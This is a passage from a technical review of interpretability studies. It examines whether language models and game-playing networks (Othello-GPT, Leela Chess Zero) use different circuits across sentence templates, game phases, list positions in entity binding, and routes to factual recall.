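| Other prompt's circuit | 0.26 | −0.22 |

The circuit from the senators prompt makes the model prefer the wrong verb on the other prompt. But the other prompt's circuit preserves most of the preference for the right verb on the senators prompt, even though the two circuits share less than a quarter of their edges.

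The corrupted prompts may contribute to the difference. For "The senators like to watch", the corrupted prompt is "The senator likes to watch", so the first verb changes along with the noun. The model could use "like" instead of the subject to determine whether the missing verb should be singular or plural, and the circuit would then include the edges that do this. "The teachers the parent" has no earlier verb. Three of the 15 frames provide this cue, and a linguist wouldn't put those three in a category of their own, since one is a relative clause and the other two join verbs with "and".

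### Are unlimited templates a problem?

Wu and colleagues conclude from these groups that finding a complete circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because people can express a task in an unlimited number of templates and different templates use different circuits. In the abstract of the conference version, they call it impossible. They add that researchers who adjust a circuit to steer a model can't be sure what will happen on templates they haven't tried.

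The conclusion about complete circuits doesn't follow unless the number of circuits keeps growing with the number of templates. In GPT-2 small, 15 templates gave only two groups. If the next hundred templates all fell into those two groups, researchers could combine two circuits and cover agreement quite well, but they couldn't if every tenth template started a new group. They could test this directly by adding templates and counting the groups. The warning about steering is more convincing because it holds even if there are few groups. Researchers won't know which group an untested template belongs to, and the teachers example shows that steering with the wrong circuit can be worse than not steering at all.

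Wu and colleagues also argue that a single circuit should be possible, since people can solve such a task with one method. They wondered whether sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to be zero, would make a model merge its circuits. Their sparse models can only handle Python code, so they couldn't test agreement. Instead, they had the models close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and predict what follows "else" or "elif". They compared circuits from different templates, with each circuit containing about 5% of the model's edges.

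Reducing the number of nonzero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the average overlap between templates from 0.31 to 0.34 for quotation marks and from 0.36 to 0.45 for "else" and "elif". But the overlap between the two tasks also rose, so the sparser models may just reuse the same edges for more purposes. Sparse models also had no more overlap between templates than the ordinary models with the most similar performance. For quotation marks, the overlap was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one, and for "else" and "elif" it was 0.39 in both. Sparse training didn't remove the differences between templates, at least in these small models.

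### Is agreement a category for the model?

Wu and colleagues split one kind of agreement into two groups, but Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found links between different kinds of agreement. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, they examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. Its creators had grouped the phenomena into 12 categories based on linguistic theory.

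For each phenomenon, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected the 1% of units (single numbers in the residual stream) whose activation at the end of the sentence differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical versions. Sets selected from two halves of the data for the same phenomenon shared 63 to 95% of their units, while random sets would share about 1%. Different phenomena within the same category shared on average 69% of their units for agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books"), 40% for subject-verb agreement, and 23% for agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Phenomena from different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23% of their units, while agreement phenomena shared 6 to 8% with other grammatical phenomena.

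These models therefore partly share the category of agreement with linguists, but not several other categories. For example, the phenomena that BLiMP groups under "quantifiers" shared very few units with one another, although the units for each phenomenon were consistent.

The overlap between the units for different kinds of agreement could partly reflect a response to unexpected words rather than to grammar. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the syntax. The units that responded to this change had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, not far below the 15 to 23% overlap between kinds of agreement.

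The distance between related words could also matter. A finer search selected mostly MLP units for agreement, and attention units for filler-gap sentences and some other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues suggest that MLPs handle relations between nearby words and attention handles relations between distant ones. If so, what looks like a category for agreement may partly be a category for relations between nearby words.

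These results don't contradict the two template groups in GPT-2 small. Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked for units that respond after the right or wrong form has appeared, whereas Wu and colleagues traced how the model chooses the verb. A model could choose verbs by different routes and still detect errors in a shared way. The causal evidence is limited. Setting a phenomenon's units to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. With average activations instead of zeros, the drops were 7.9 points for the phenomenon's units and 5.8 for random units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues didn't test whether removing the units shared by two kinds of agreement lowers accuracy on both.

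### Filler-gap sentences

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions have the same structure, and most theories treat them as related.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether Pythia models represent seven of these constructions in a similar way. They paired each sentence with one that has no gap, such as "I know that the man liked him". Then they trained a direction a in the residual stream and patched only the part of the activation along it:

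new b = b + (s·a − b·a) a

Here b is the activation on the sentence being changed and s is the activation on the other sentence. If the direction represents the presence of a filler, patching it from the "who" sentence into the "that" sentence should make the model predict a full stop instead of "him" after "liked". This method is called distributed alignment search (DAS).

To test whether the seven constructions share a direction, Boguraev and colleagues trained a direction on six of them and tested it on the seventh. It had a much larger effect on the seventh construction than on two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement over a similar distance ("The boys that the man liked are"). The other required the same choice between a full stop and "him" but had no filler. Distance and the choice of output word therefore don't explain the transfer.

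Some differences that theories usually ignore did affect transfer. Transfer was weaker between sentences about people ("who") and sentences about things ("what"), even within one construction. Common constructions tended to transfer well to rare ones, though relative clauses, the most common, transferred poorly. Directions trained on one-clause sentences lost much of their effect at the first verb of two-clause sentences and recovered only near the gap. Boguraev and colleagues point out that the first verb in these sentences has to be one like "say" or "know", so the change in vocabulary may explain the loss.

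Different components may produce a shared direction in different constructions. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) therefore patches individual attention heads and MLP layers in the same seven constructions. In Pythia 1B, three heads in layers 7 and 9 stand out in all seven, but not in a control that matches a capital to its country over a similar distance.

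Kumon and Yanaka did the same for eight constructions that allow words such as "any" and "ever", which normally need a negation, a question or something similar earlier in the sentence. Linguists have often tried to explain these constructions with a single principle, but the important components varied between constructions. The sentences came from similar templates, so a common layout isn't enough to make a model use the same heads.

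The study also raises a doubt about DAS. Directions trained with it no longer worked well when Kumon and Yanaka tested them on new templates with entirely different vocabulary, while patching whole components gave consistent results. Some of the effect of "who" and "what" that Boguraev and colleagues found could therefore come from directions that fit the training words too closely.

Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences improved or stayed the same, including on sentences with gaps in places they hadn't studied. Subject-verb agreement also improved, but only when a prepositional phrase or relative clause separated the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads track hierarchical structure in general. A simpler possibility is that the heads carry information past intervening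 words, whatever the construction. Either way, the three heads seem to serve both filler-gap sentences and some cases of subject-verb agreement, which linguists put in separate categories.

### Separating grammar from position, length and words

The filler-gap studies find more sharing than Wu and colleagues do, partly because of the sentences they chose. All seven filler-gap constructions have nearly the same layout, with a filler, then "the", a noun and a verb, so the model always has to carry information over a similar distance. In the agreement templates, the distance and the last word change along with the construction, so a difference between circuits could come from any of the three. The studies also use different models, and one side compares single-prompt circuits while the other compares directions or heads.

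To find out whether a model uses a grammatical category, researchers would have to vary grammar and surface features independently. Finlayson and colleagues came close by varying whether an adverb preceded the verb and whether the verb was in a main or relative clause, but they didn't combine the adverb with the relative clause, as in "The friend that the lawyers often like". The circuit for this sentence should be more like the one for "The lawyers often like" if position determines the circuit, and more like the one for "The friend that the lawyers like" if the type of clause does.

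Researchers can also match length and the last word. "The farmer near the parents probably" and "The farmer the parents love probably" have the same number of words between the subject and the missing verb, and both end in "probably". Any remaining difference between their circuits is more likely to come from the contrast between a phrase and a clause, although the different words "near" and "love" could also contribute. To rule out word choice, researchers could find the circuit with one vocabulary and test it with another, as Kumon and Yanaka did, and include both common and rare words.

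Researchers would also need several samples from each kind of sentence, because Méloux and colleagues find that small changes in the data can yield very different circuits. There would be good evidence for a grammatical category if two relative-clause sentences that differ in length, wording and position had more similar circuits than a relative-clause sentence and a prepositional-phrase sentence matched on all three.

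## Do game-playing models work differently in different phases of a game?

Unlike sentence templates, the phases of a board game have no clear boundaries, so a researcher who sorts positions into opening, middlegame and endgame has to decide where each phase starts. Many other things change as a game goes on, which makes it hard to find the cause of a difference between phases. The best evidence that a model computes differently late in a game comes from Othello. In chess, researchers have found that different components matter in different types of position, but they sorted the positions by tactics, not by phase.

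### Reading a board out of a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no legal move misses a turn.

Othello-GPT is an 8-layer transformer that Li and colleagues trained on 20 million games to predict the next move. It receives each game as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. The players in these games choose legal moves at random, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

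Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can read the board from the model's activations, but their accuracy depends on how the squares are labelled. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", the probes were right at most 75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99.6% with "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the piece belongs to the player about to move.

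Nanda and colleagues also edited this internal board. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations. If the edited board has N legal moves, the model's N most probable moves should be those legal moves. The researchers counted the illegal moves among these N moves plus the legal moves missing from them. This error averaged 2.72 without the edit and 0.10 with it over 1,000 test cases, so the model uses the board to choose its moves.

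### When the moves come before the board

If the model first works out the board and then the legal moves, the board should be correct in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this separately for each move number. They recorded the first layer in which the probes got all 64 squares right, and the first in which the N most probable moves were the N legal ones. To get predictions from a middle layer, they applied the model's final output step to that layer's activations, a technique known as the logit lens.

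From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Pooling positions from the whole game could have hidden this change. As an invented example, if the moves came first in none of the positions up to move 30 and in 30% of the later ones, the pooled rate would be 15%, which a researcher might put down to errors in the probes.

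Part of the change could come from the way the test works. If a probe is right on each square 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right 73% of the time, but only 38% of the time if its accuracy per square is 98.5%. The probes become less accurate late in the game, which would delay the correct board even if the model still found its moves the same way. To check for this, Nanda and colleagues tried requiring only 90% of the squares to be right, and then only the squares that make the legal moves possible. The moves still came first in many late positions.

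The test for moves also gets easier as the board fills. With 40 empty squares and 10 legal moves, picking 10 empty squares at random would almost never give the right list. With three empty squares and two legal moves, picking two at random would be right a third of the time. A probe can already detect which squares are empty with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads. Comparing the model with random guesses among the empty squares would show how much of the late-game pattern needs another explanation.

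Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have a simpler circuit that works late in the game. It might combine whether a square is empty with features such as whether the player's discs surround it. But when they edited the board in 1,000 end games, the error was only 0.112, compared with 1.988 without the edit. They therefore propose that the model has multiple circuits for finding legal moves, and that the one using the full board remains active to the end.

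The low error limits how often a circuit that ignores the colours of the discs could determine the output. If the model ignored the edit in some positions, those positions would have an average error of about 2, so they could make up at most about 6% of the sample. The limit would be higher if they were mostly positions where the edit changes few legal moves. The result doesn't rule out a simpler circuit that checks whether the player's discs surround a square, though, because such a circuit might respond to the edit.

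Nanda and colleagues also offer a rival explanation, in which early layers make a rough prediction from simple cues and later layers correct it using the board. The model could then use the same cues at move 10 and at move 50, but they would give the right answer by themselves only at move 50. This would explain both the timing and the effect of the edit without a circuit specific to the endgame.

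At the start of a game, the board and the legal moves sometimes both appear in the first layer. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised openings. This is plausible because there are only 244 ways to play the first four moves, and each would occur about 82,000 times on average in 20 million games. But early boards are also simple, with few discs and few changes of colour, so a general method might need only one layer too. Researchers could train a model on games without certain openings and see whether it still gets those openings right in the first layer.

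### What the label "end game" leaves unclear

The 1,000 end games are positions after move 30. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) describes serious Othello play as starting with an opening of 10 to 20 moves that draws on large databases and ending with 20 to 30 moves played perfectly by searching every continuation. These phases matter to someone who wants to win, but Othello-GPT learned from random games, which give it no reason to use them. Nanda and colleagues found the change near move 30 by looking at each move number, not by starting from such phases.

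The move number can't be separated from the number of empty squares in ordinary games. Each move fills one square and the move list doesn't record missed turns, so 60 − t squares are always empty after t moves. The number of legal moves tends to fall late in the game, but it varies between positions with the same move number, so researchers can study its effect separately. A longer game also contains more colour changes to keep track of, which might explain why the probes become less accurate.

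In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) study how Othello-GPT represents illegal moves. They call the move number "the strongest nuisance variable" in one experiment, and control for it by using 40 positions from each move number from 10 to 34. They also report that the cumulative probability of an illegal move reaches 7.1% by move 58, but this probability would tend to rise over a game even if the model were equally reliable on every move.

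Different rules can also apply in different phases. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board and the latest move. In layer 5, compact rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. One such rule might be that a square is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own.

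To test the rules, Singh and colleagues ablated the neurons for one pattern that makes a move on a particular square legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons matter more for their own pattern, but the move usually kept at least 1% of its original probability even when that pattern was present, so they infer that the model has other mechanisms they missed.

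Such rules could produce different circuits for different phases even if every neuron had the same function throughout the game. For example, if long lines of trapped discs are more common late in the game, a circuit found on late positions would include more of the neurons that detect them. Singh and colleagues didn't split their results by move number, so we don't know whether their rules explain early and late positions equally well.

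### Chess puzzles chosen for look-ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a chess network considers future moves. The network, which proposes moves for the engine Leela Chess Zero, is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. The full engine also searches through possible continuations, but Jenner and colleagues tested the network without this search.

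They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess. Each has a single winning move and a best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

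In the roughly 22,500 puzzles that remained, Leela's first move depended strongly on activations at the square where the third move would land. Replacing that square's layer 10 activations with those from a slightly altered board had an effect equivalent, on average, to reducing the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, which is all that Jenner and colleagues claim. They chose puzzles that were unlikely to be solvable from simple cues. They also chose altered boards that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the smaller network. These choices make look-ahead easier to find, but they don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary positions.

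Filtering also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move from 47% to 83%. Such replies often capture a sacrificed piece. Jenner and colleagues found much weaker effects in puzzles where the two squares differ, so their overall averages mainly describe puzzles where the squares are the same.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the same puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head 12 in layer 12, which carries information from the third move's square to the first's, mattered most when only the first two moves shared a square. When all three did, two heads in layer 11 stood out instead. When all three squares differed, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz also found that head 12 mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while head 17 in the same layer was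 more active in the other puzzles.

We can see differences between these categories that are lost in the pooled results, but the categories aren't phases of the game. They could be related to phase, for example if checkmate puzzles tend to have more pieces on the board, but we can't determine from Cruz's results whether phase has its own effect.

### When look-ahead finds a move that Leela doesn't play

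By keeping only puzzles that Leela solves, Jenner and colleagues excluded cases in which the network finds the right move internally but plays another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to look for such cases. They compared three sets of puzzles:

| Set | Puzzles | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 23,601 | Hard for a smaller network, solved by Leela |
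| Forgotten | 8,648 | Equally hard, with the right move ranked first in some middle layer but not at the end |
| General | 10,000 | Lichess puzzles with one clearly best line |

Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. But the solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela's top choice was a quiet move in 68.3%.

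Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, which overrides the solution in the last layers. To test the idea, they steered layer 13 so that Leela placed less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set, its solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, while steering in random directions helped much less.

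To measure the preference for safety, they used Stockfish 8, a chess engine with handwritten formulas for concepts such as king safety and threats. For each concept c and each layer, they calculated the expected change from the next move:

Δc = Σ π(m) × (c after move m − c before it)

The sum runs over all legal moves, and π(m) is the probability the layer's prediction assigns to move m. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

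Stockfish has a midgame and an endgame version of each concept, and blends their scores according to the phase of the game. If king safety scores 40 in the midgame version and 10 in the endgame one, and the position counts as three quarters midgame, the blended score is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 10 = 32.5.

Despite these labels, the analysis doesn't compare phases of the game. Sandmann and colleagues applied all the versions to the same 10,000 positions from computer games and averaged over them, so their curve for endgame king safety includes positions from the opening and middlegame. The shift towards safety could occur throughout the game or only in some phases, and the averages can't show which. The averages also depend on the mix of positions. For example, a concept about queens always scores zero once the queens are gone. The early, middle and late phases that Sandmann and colleagues describe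 are groups of layers in the network.

### How to test for a phase-specific circuit

The evidence for phase-specific circuits is thin. In Othello-GPT, the main evidence is the order in which the moves and the board become correct. None of these studies found one circuit on early positions and another on late positions, then tested each on the other group. None of the chess studies sorted positions by phase.

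For Othello-GPT, researchers could choose positions after move 20 and after move 45, with equal numbers having four and eight legal moves at each point. They could pair move lists that differ only in the last move, so that a particular square is legal in one and illegal in the other. The lines that make the square legal should have similar lengths and directions in all four groups. Otherwise, a difference between circuits could simply reflect different rules.

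They would then find a circuit for each group and test it on the other groups, using fresh samples from the same group to measure how much faithfulness varies by chance. If the stage of the game matters, circuits should transfer poorly between moves 20 and 45, even when the number of legal moves is the same. If the number of legal moves matters instead, circuits should transfer poorly between positions with four and eight legal moves, even at the same stage. A failed transfer would be more direct evidence of a second mechanism than the order in which moves and board appear, though it wouldn't establish one by itself.

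To separate the effect of the move number from that of the number of empty squares, researchers would have to edit the model's internal board. Nanda and colleagues could make the model treat an occupied square as empty, with an average error of only 0.02. Doing this to several squares after move 45 would increase the number of empty squares without changing the move number. If the correct moves then appeared in a later layer, the number of empty squares would be the more likely cause. But Nanda and colleagues changed one square at a time, and several edits at once might not work as well.

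In chess, researchers could compare puzzles that have many pieces left with puzzles that have few. They should match the two groups on which moves share a square and whether the line ends in checkmate, because Cruz found that both affect which heads matter. They should also check how the filter affects each group. If the smaller network solves more puzzles with few pieces, the filter would leave unusually hard endgame puzzles, and a difference in circuits could come from difficulty instead of phase.

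## Can a finer division reveal mechanisms that an earlier study had merged?

Entity binding and factual recall each had a widely accepted explanation until researchers divided the inputs more finely. They sorted entity-binding prompts by the answer's position in a list, and factual-recall prompts by how the model could have reached its answer.

### Finding an object by its place in the list

An entity-binding prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the". To answer "key", the model has to pair each object with its box. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that models mark both members of a pair with matching vectors, called binding IDs. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) then found a small set of directions in the activations that mainly encodes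 the order of the pairs. Editing activations along these directions tended to make the models connect an item with a different partner.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found a circuit for this task in Llama-7B, using prompts with seven boxes. It has 72 attention heads in four groups, which work in sequence:

1. At the first mention of the queried box, heads collect information about that part of the list.
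2. At the second mention, in the unfinished sentence, other heads pick this information up.
3. A third group moves it to the last token.
4. Heads at the last token use it to attend to the right object.

Prakash and colleagues found that the information was the position of the queried box in the list, rather than the box's name or the object inside it. The circuit completed 66% of prompts correctly, the same as the full model, for a faithfulness of 1.0.

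That score shows that these heads, together with the MLP layers, are enough to match the model's accuracy, but the heads may pass on more than position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports that explanations using position alone predicted models' behaviour well for lists of two or three pairs but poorly for lists of seven.

### Three ways to find the same answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 clauses and sorted the results by the position of the clause the model was asked about. They also varied which member of the clause the model had to supply, whereas in some earlier studies it had to supply only the last one.

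Take a list of four clauses, which state in turn that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea. If the question is "What does Tim love?", the model could find "tea" in three ways:

- With a **positional** mechanism, it works out that the question concerns the fourth clause and retrieves the food or drink from that clause.
- With a **lexical** mechanism, it carries "Tim" to the end of the prompt and retrieves whatever the list pairs with Tim.
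- With a **reflexive** mechanism, it carries a pointer to "tea" and retrieves the token that the pointer matches.

A model needs something like the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes before the word in the question. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the lexical mechanism would need information about "tea" at the token "Tim". That information isn't available there, because "tea" comes after "Tim" and a token can't attend to later tokens. The model can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer, moves it to the last token and uses it to find "Tim". The same applies to the key in box D, because the object comes before its box.

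All three mechanisms give the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so no sorting of ordinary prompts would be enough to separate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt for each original. In this example, Joe now loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is "What does Ann love?" They ran the model on the second prompt, took the residual stream at the last token just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the run on the original prompt. Each mechanism then predicts a different output:

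| Mechanism | What the patch carries | Output from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second clause" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | | tea |

In Gemma-2-2B, with 20 clauses, the output almost always followed the positional mechanism when the patch pointed to the first or last clause, but only about 20% of the time when it pointed to the middle of the list. Many of the other outputs followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism. The outputs that matched none of the three mechanisms mostly came from clauses near the one the patch pointed to, so the model still has a blurred positional signal there.

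The answer's position in its clause also matters. One task had three items per clause, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument. The reflexive mechanism contributed more when the answer was the first item, and the lexical mechanism contributed more when it was the last. Both contributed when it was in the middle.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and it became stronger as they increased the number of clauses from 3 to 20. To check whether text length was responsible, they padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until all the prompts were equally long. The results changed little, so the number of clauses seems to matter more than the number of words.

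In the patching test, "pie" is both the target of the pointer and the correct answer to the second prompt, so the patch might contain the finished answer instead of a pointer. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed Ann's food in the second prompt to "cod", which isn't in the original list. When they patched at the same layer, the model didn't answer "cod". We would expect this if the patch held a pointer with nothing to match. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer "cod". The answer was therefore present only from the later layer, and the model can answer with words missing from the list.

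### How much does each mechanism explain?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives a score to the candidate answer in each clause i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; p, σ_p²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The w terms are weights fitted to the data. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ_p that depends on where p is in the list.

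For example, suppose w_pos is 10 and the positional mechanism points to clause 10 of 20, where the curve is wide (σ = 3). Clause 10 then scores 1.33 and clause 11 scores 1.26, so position barely favours the right clause. A lexical weight of 4 would raise clause 10 to 5.33 and settle the matter. Near the end of the list, with σ = 0.5, the clause at the centre of the curve would score 7.98 and its neighbour 1.08, and position would be enough. (These numbers are invented.)

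To test the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared its predicted probabilities with the model's on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. For Gemma-2-2B on the music task, averaged over the three places the answer can have in its clause, the results were:

| Explanation | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Position only, with all probability on one clause | 0.44 |
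| Equal probability for every clause | 0.50 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the difference between 0.44 and 0.95. More than half of it, the rise from 0.44 to 0.76, comes from letting the positional signal be blurred, which isn't a new mechanism. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms account for the remaining rise to 0.95, which is still large.

How much each mechanism contributes also depends on where the answer comes in its clause. When the answer came last, leaving out the lexical mechanism lowered the similarity from 0.94 to 0.75, while leaving out the reflexive one lowered it only to 0.92. When the answer came first, leaving out the lexical mechanism made almost no difference, but leaving out the reflexive one lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69. A study that used only questions whose answer came last could easily have missed the reflexive mechanism.

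The formula predicts averages over 150 patched runs for each combination of p, l and r, so it may fit single prompts less well. The patches also create a conflict that ordinary prompts don't contain. The experiment gives good evidence that the model can use each kind of information, but it measures less directly how much the model needs each one when they all agree.

All three mechanisms can be active on the same prompt, in proportions that depend on the item's position. Splitting the prompts into early, middle and late items therefore wouldn't isolate one mechanism in each group. A circuit found on middle items alone would probably still combine parts of all three.

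### Does a gradual change justify separate categories?

Rai and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each position. Their prompts listed eight objects in boxes, and each of eight datasets always asked about the same place in the list. These datasets supply some of the 136 pairs of prompt variants that they compared across their four tasks. Two of the circuits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had these faithfulness scores:

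| Item in question | Circuit for the 1st item | Circuit for the 8th item |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 2nd | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 3rd | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 4th | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 5th | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 6th | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7th | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 8th | 0.27 | 0.93 |

The circuit for the first item works fairly well up to the seventh but scores 0.27 on the eighth, where the eighth item's own circuit scores 0.93. The circuit for the eighth item works on every position. Rai and colleagues describe the first circuit's drop as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, but their full results give that circuit 0.80 on its own prompts.

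Edge overlap changes much more evenly. Circuits for neighbouring positions have a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76, and the index falls steadily with distance, to 0.41 for the first and eighth items. Rai and colleagues report 0.58 for two circuits found on separate halves of the same dataset. By this measure, circuits for neighbouring positions differ no more than two circuits for the same position might.

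The overlap therefore gives no reason to separate, for example, the fourth item from the fifth. The transfer scores suggest a division before the end of the list, since the circuits for the second to sixth items also score only 0.29 to 0.63 on the eighth. But a sharp drop in faithfulness doesn't require a sharp change in the computation. If picking the right object requires a certain signal strength, a circuit could lose relevant edges one by one and fail only when the signal becomes too weak. The drop is also less sharp in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the first item's circuit scores 0.76 on the seventh item and 0.52 on the eighth.

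Rai and colleagues also had an algorithm group the prompts by their edge scores, without using the position labels. In both models, most prompts about the first item ended up in one group and most prompts about the eighth in another, while those about the middle items were mixed. This supports separate categories for the first and eighth items, but not for each of the eight positions.

Positions may lack sharp boundaries because the model represents them as a continuum. Feng and Steinhardt found that vectors between two binding IDs often work as binding IDs, and that models confuse nearby IDs but reliably distinguish distant ones. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, report a similar result for longer texts, in which each person has several attributes, as in "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin."

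In these texts, a single position in a list isn't enough to identify an attribute. Dai and colleagues found that the models arrange attributes roughly in a grid, with the order of the people along one direction and the order of the relations (born in, living in) along the other. When they moved the activation for "Berlin" across this grid, the logit for "Berlin" was highest in the cell for Jose's current home and fell smoothly with distance from that cell's centre. So the representation can change gradually even though the model has to choose one answer. Because Dai and colleagues searched for directions that predict these two orders, their method wasn't designed to find lexical or reflexive signals.

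Distinct mechanisms can produce a gradual change across inputs if their relative contributions shift while the mechanisms themselves stay the same. Plotting each mechanism's contribution against position would then be more accurate than dividing the list into categories. For example, positional information might determine 90% of outputs at the start of a list, 50% a little later and 20% in the middle, and any boundary between "early" and "middle" would be chosen for convenience.

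The two studies would also group the positions differently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism dominates at both ends, which would put the first and last items together. But in the other study, the circuits for the first and eighth items share fewer edges than those for any other pair of positions. The model may use different edges to do the same thing at each end, in which case sorting by edges would separate prompts that share a mechanism.

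### A correct answer can come from several routes

Researchers who study factual recall often keep only the prompts that a model completes correctly, such as "Astrid Lindgren was born in" followed by "Sweden". They assume that the model recalled the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model might have guessed from the Swedish-sounding name.

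The assumption matters because Meng and colleagues' influential 2022 account of factual recall rests on 1,209 correct answers from GPT-2 XL. They used causal tracing, a form of patching. They added noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of "Sweden", and then restored one internal activation at a time to its original value. If restoring an activation recovers much of the lost probability, it probably carries information the answer depends on. The largest effects came from MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the name, and Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers recall facts about the subject.

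Saynova and colleagues checked the same 1,209 answers for cues that could have suggested the answer without any knowledge of the subject. Some cues were in the name, and others in the wording. For example, a model can complete "professionally plays the sport of ice" with "hockey" for any person. They also used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model was likely to have memorised the fact:

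| Type of correct answer | Number |
|---|---|
| A cue could have suggested the answer | 510 |
| No cue found, and a well-known subject | about 478 |
| No cue found, and an obscure subject or no page-view data | about 221 |

Keeping only correct answers for quality control also sorts inputs by the model's output, and the "correct" category can include several routes to the same output. Fewer than half of these correct answers are good candidates for recall, and some of those may be lucky guesses, which Saynova and colleagues couldn't detect because the dataset has only one prompt per fact.

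### Tracing each route separately

To study the routes one at a time, Saynova and colleagues built new datasets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They called an answer confident if it was among the model's three most likely completions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt.

| Group | Selection | Example prompt and completion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Well-known subject, confident and correct answer, no cue found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore |
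| Heuristics | Invented name, confident answer, one kind of cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": Japan |
| Guesswork | Obscure subject, answer appears for only one paraphrase | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentence whose next word isn't a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the |

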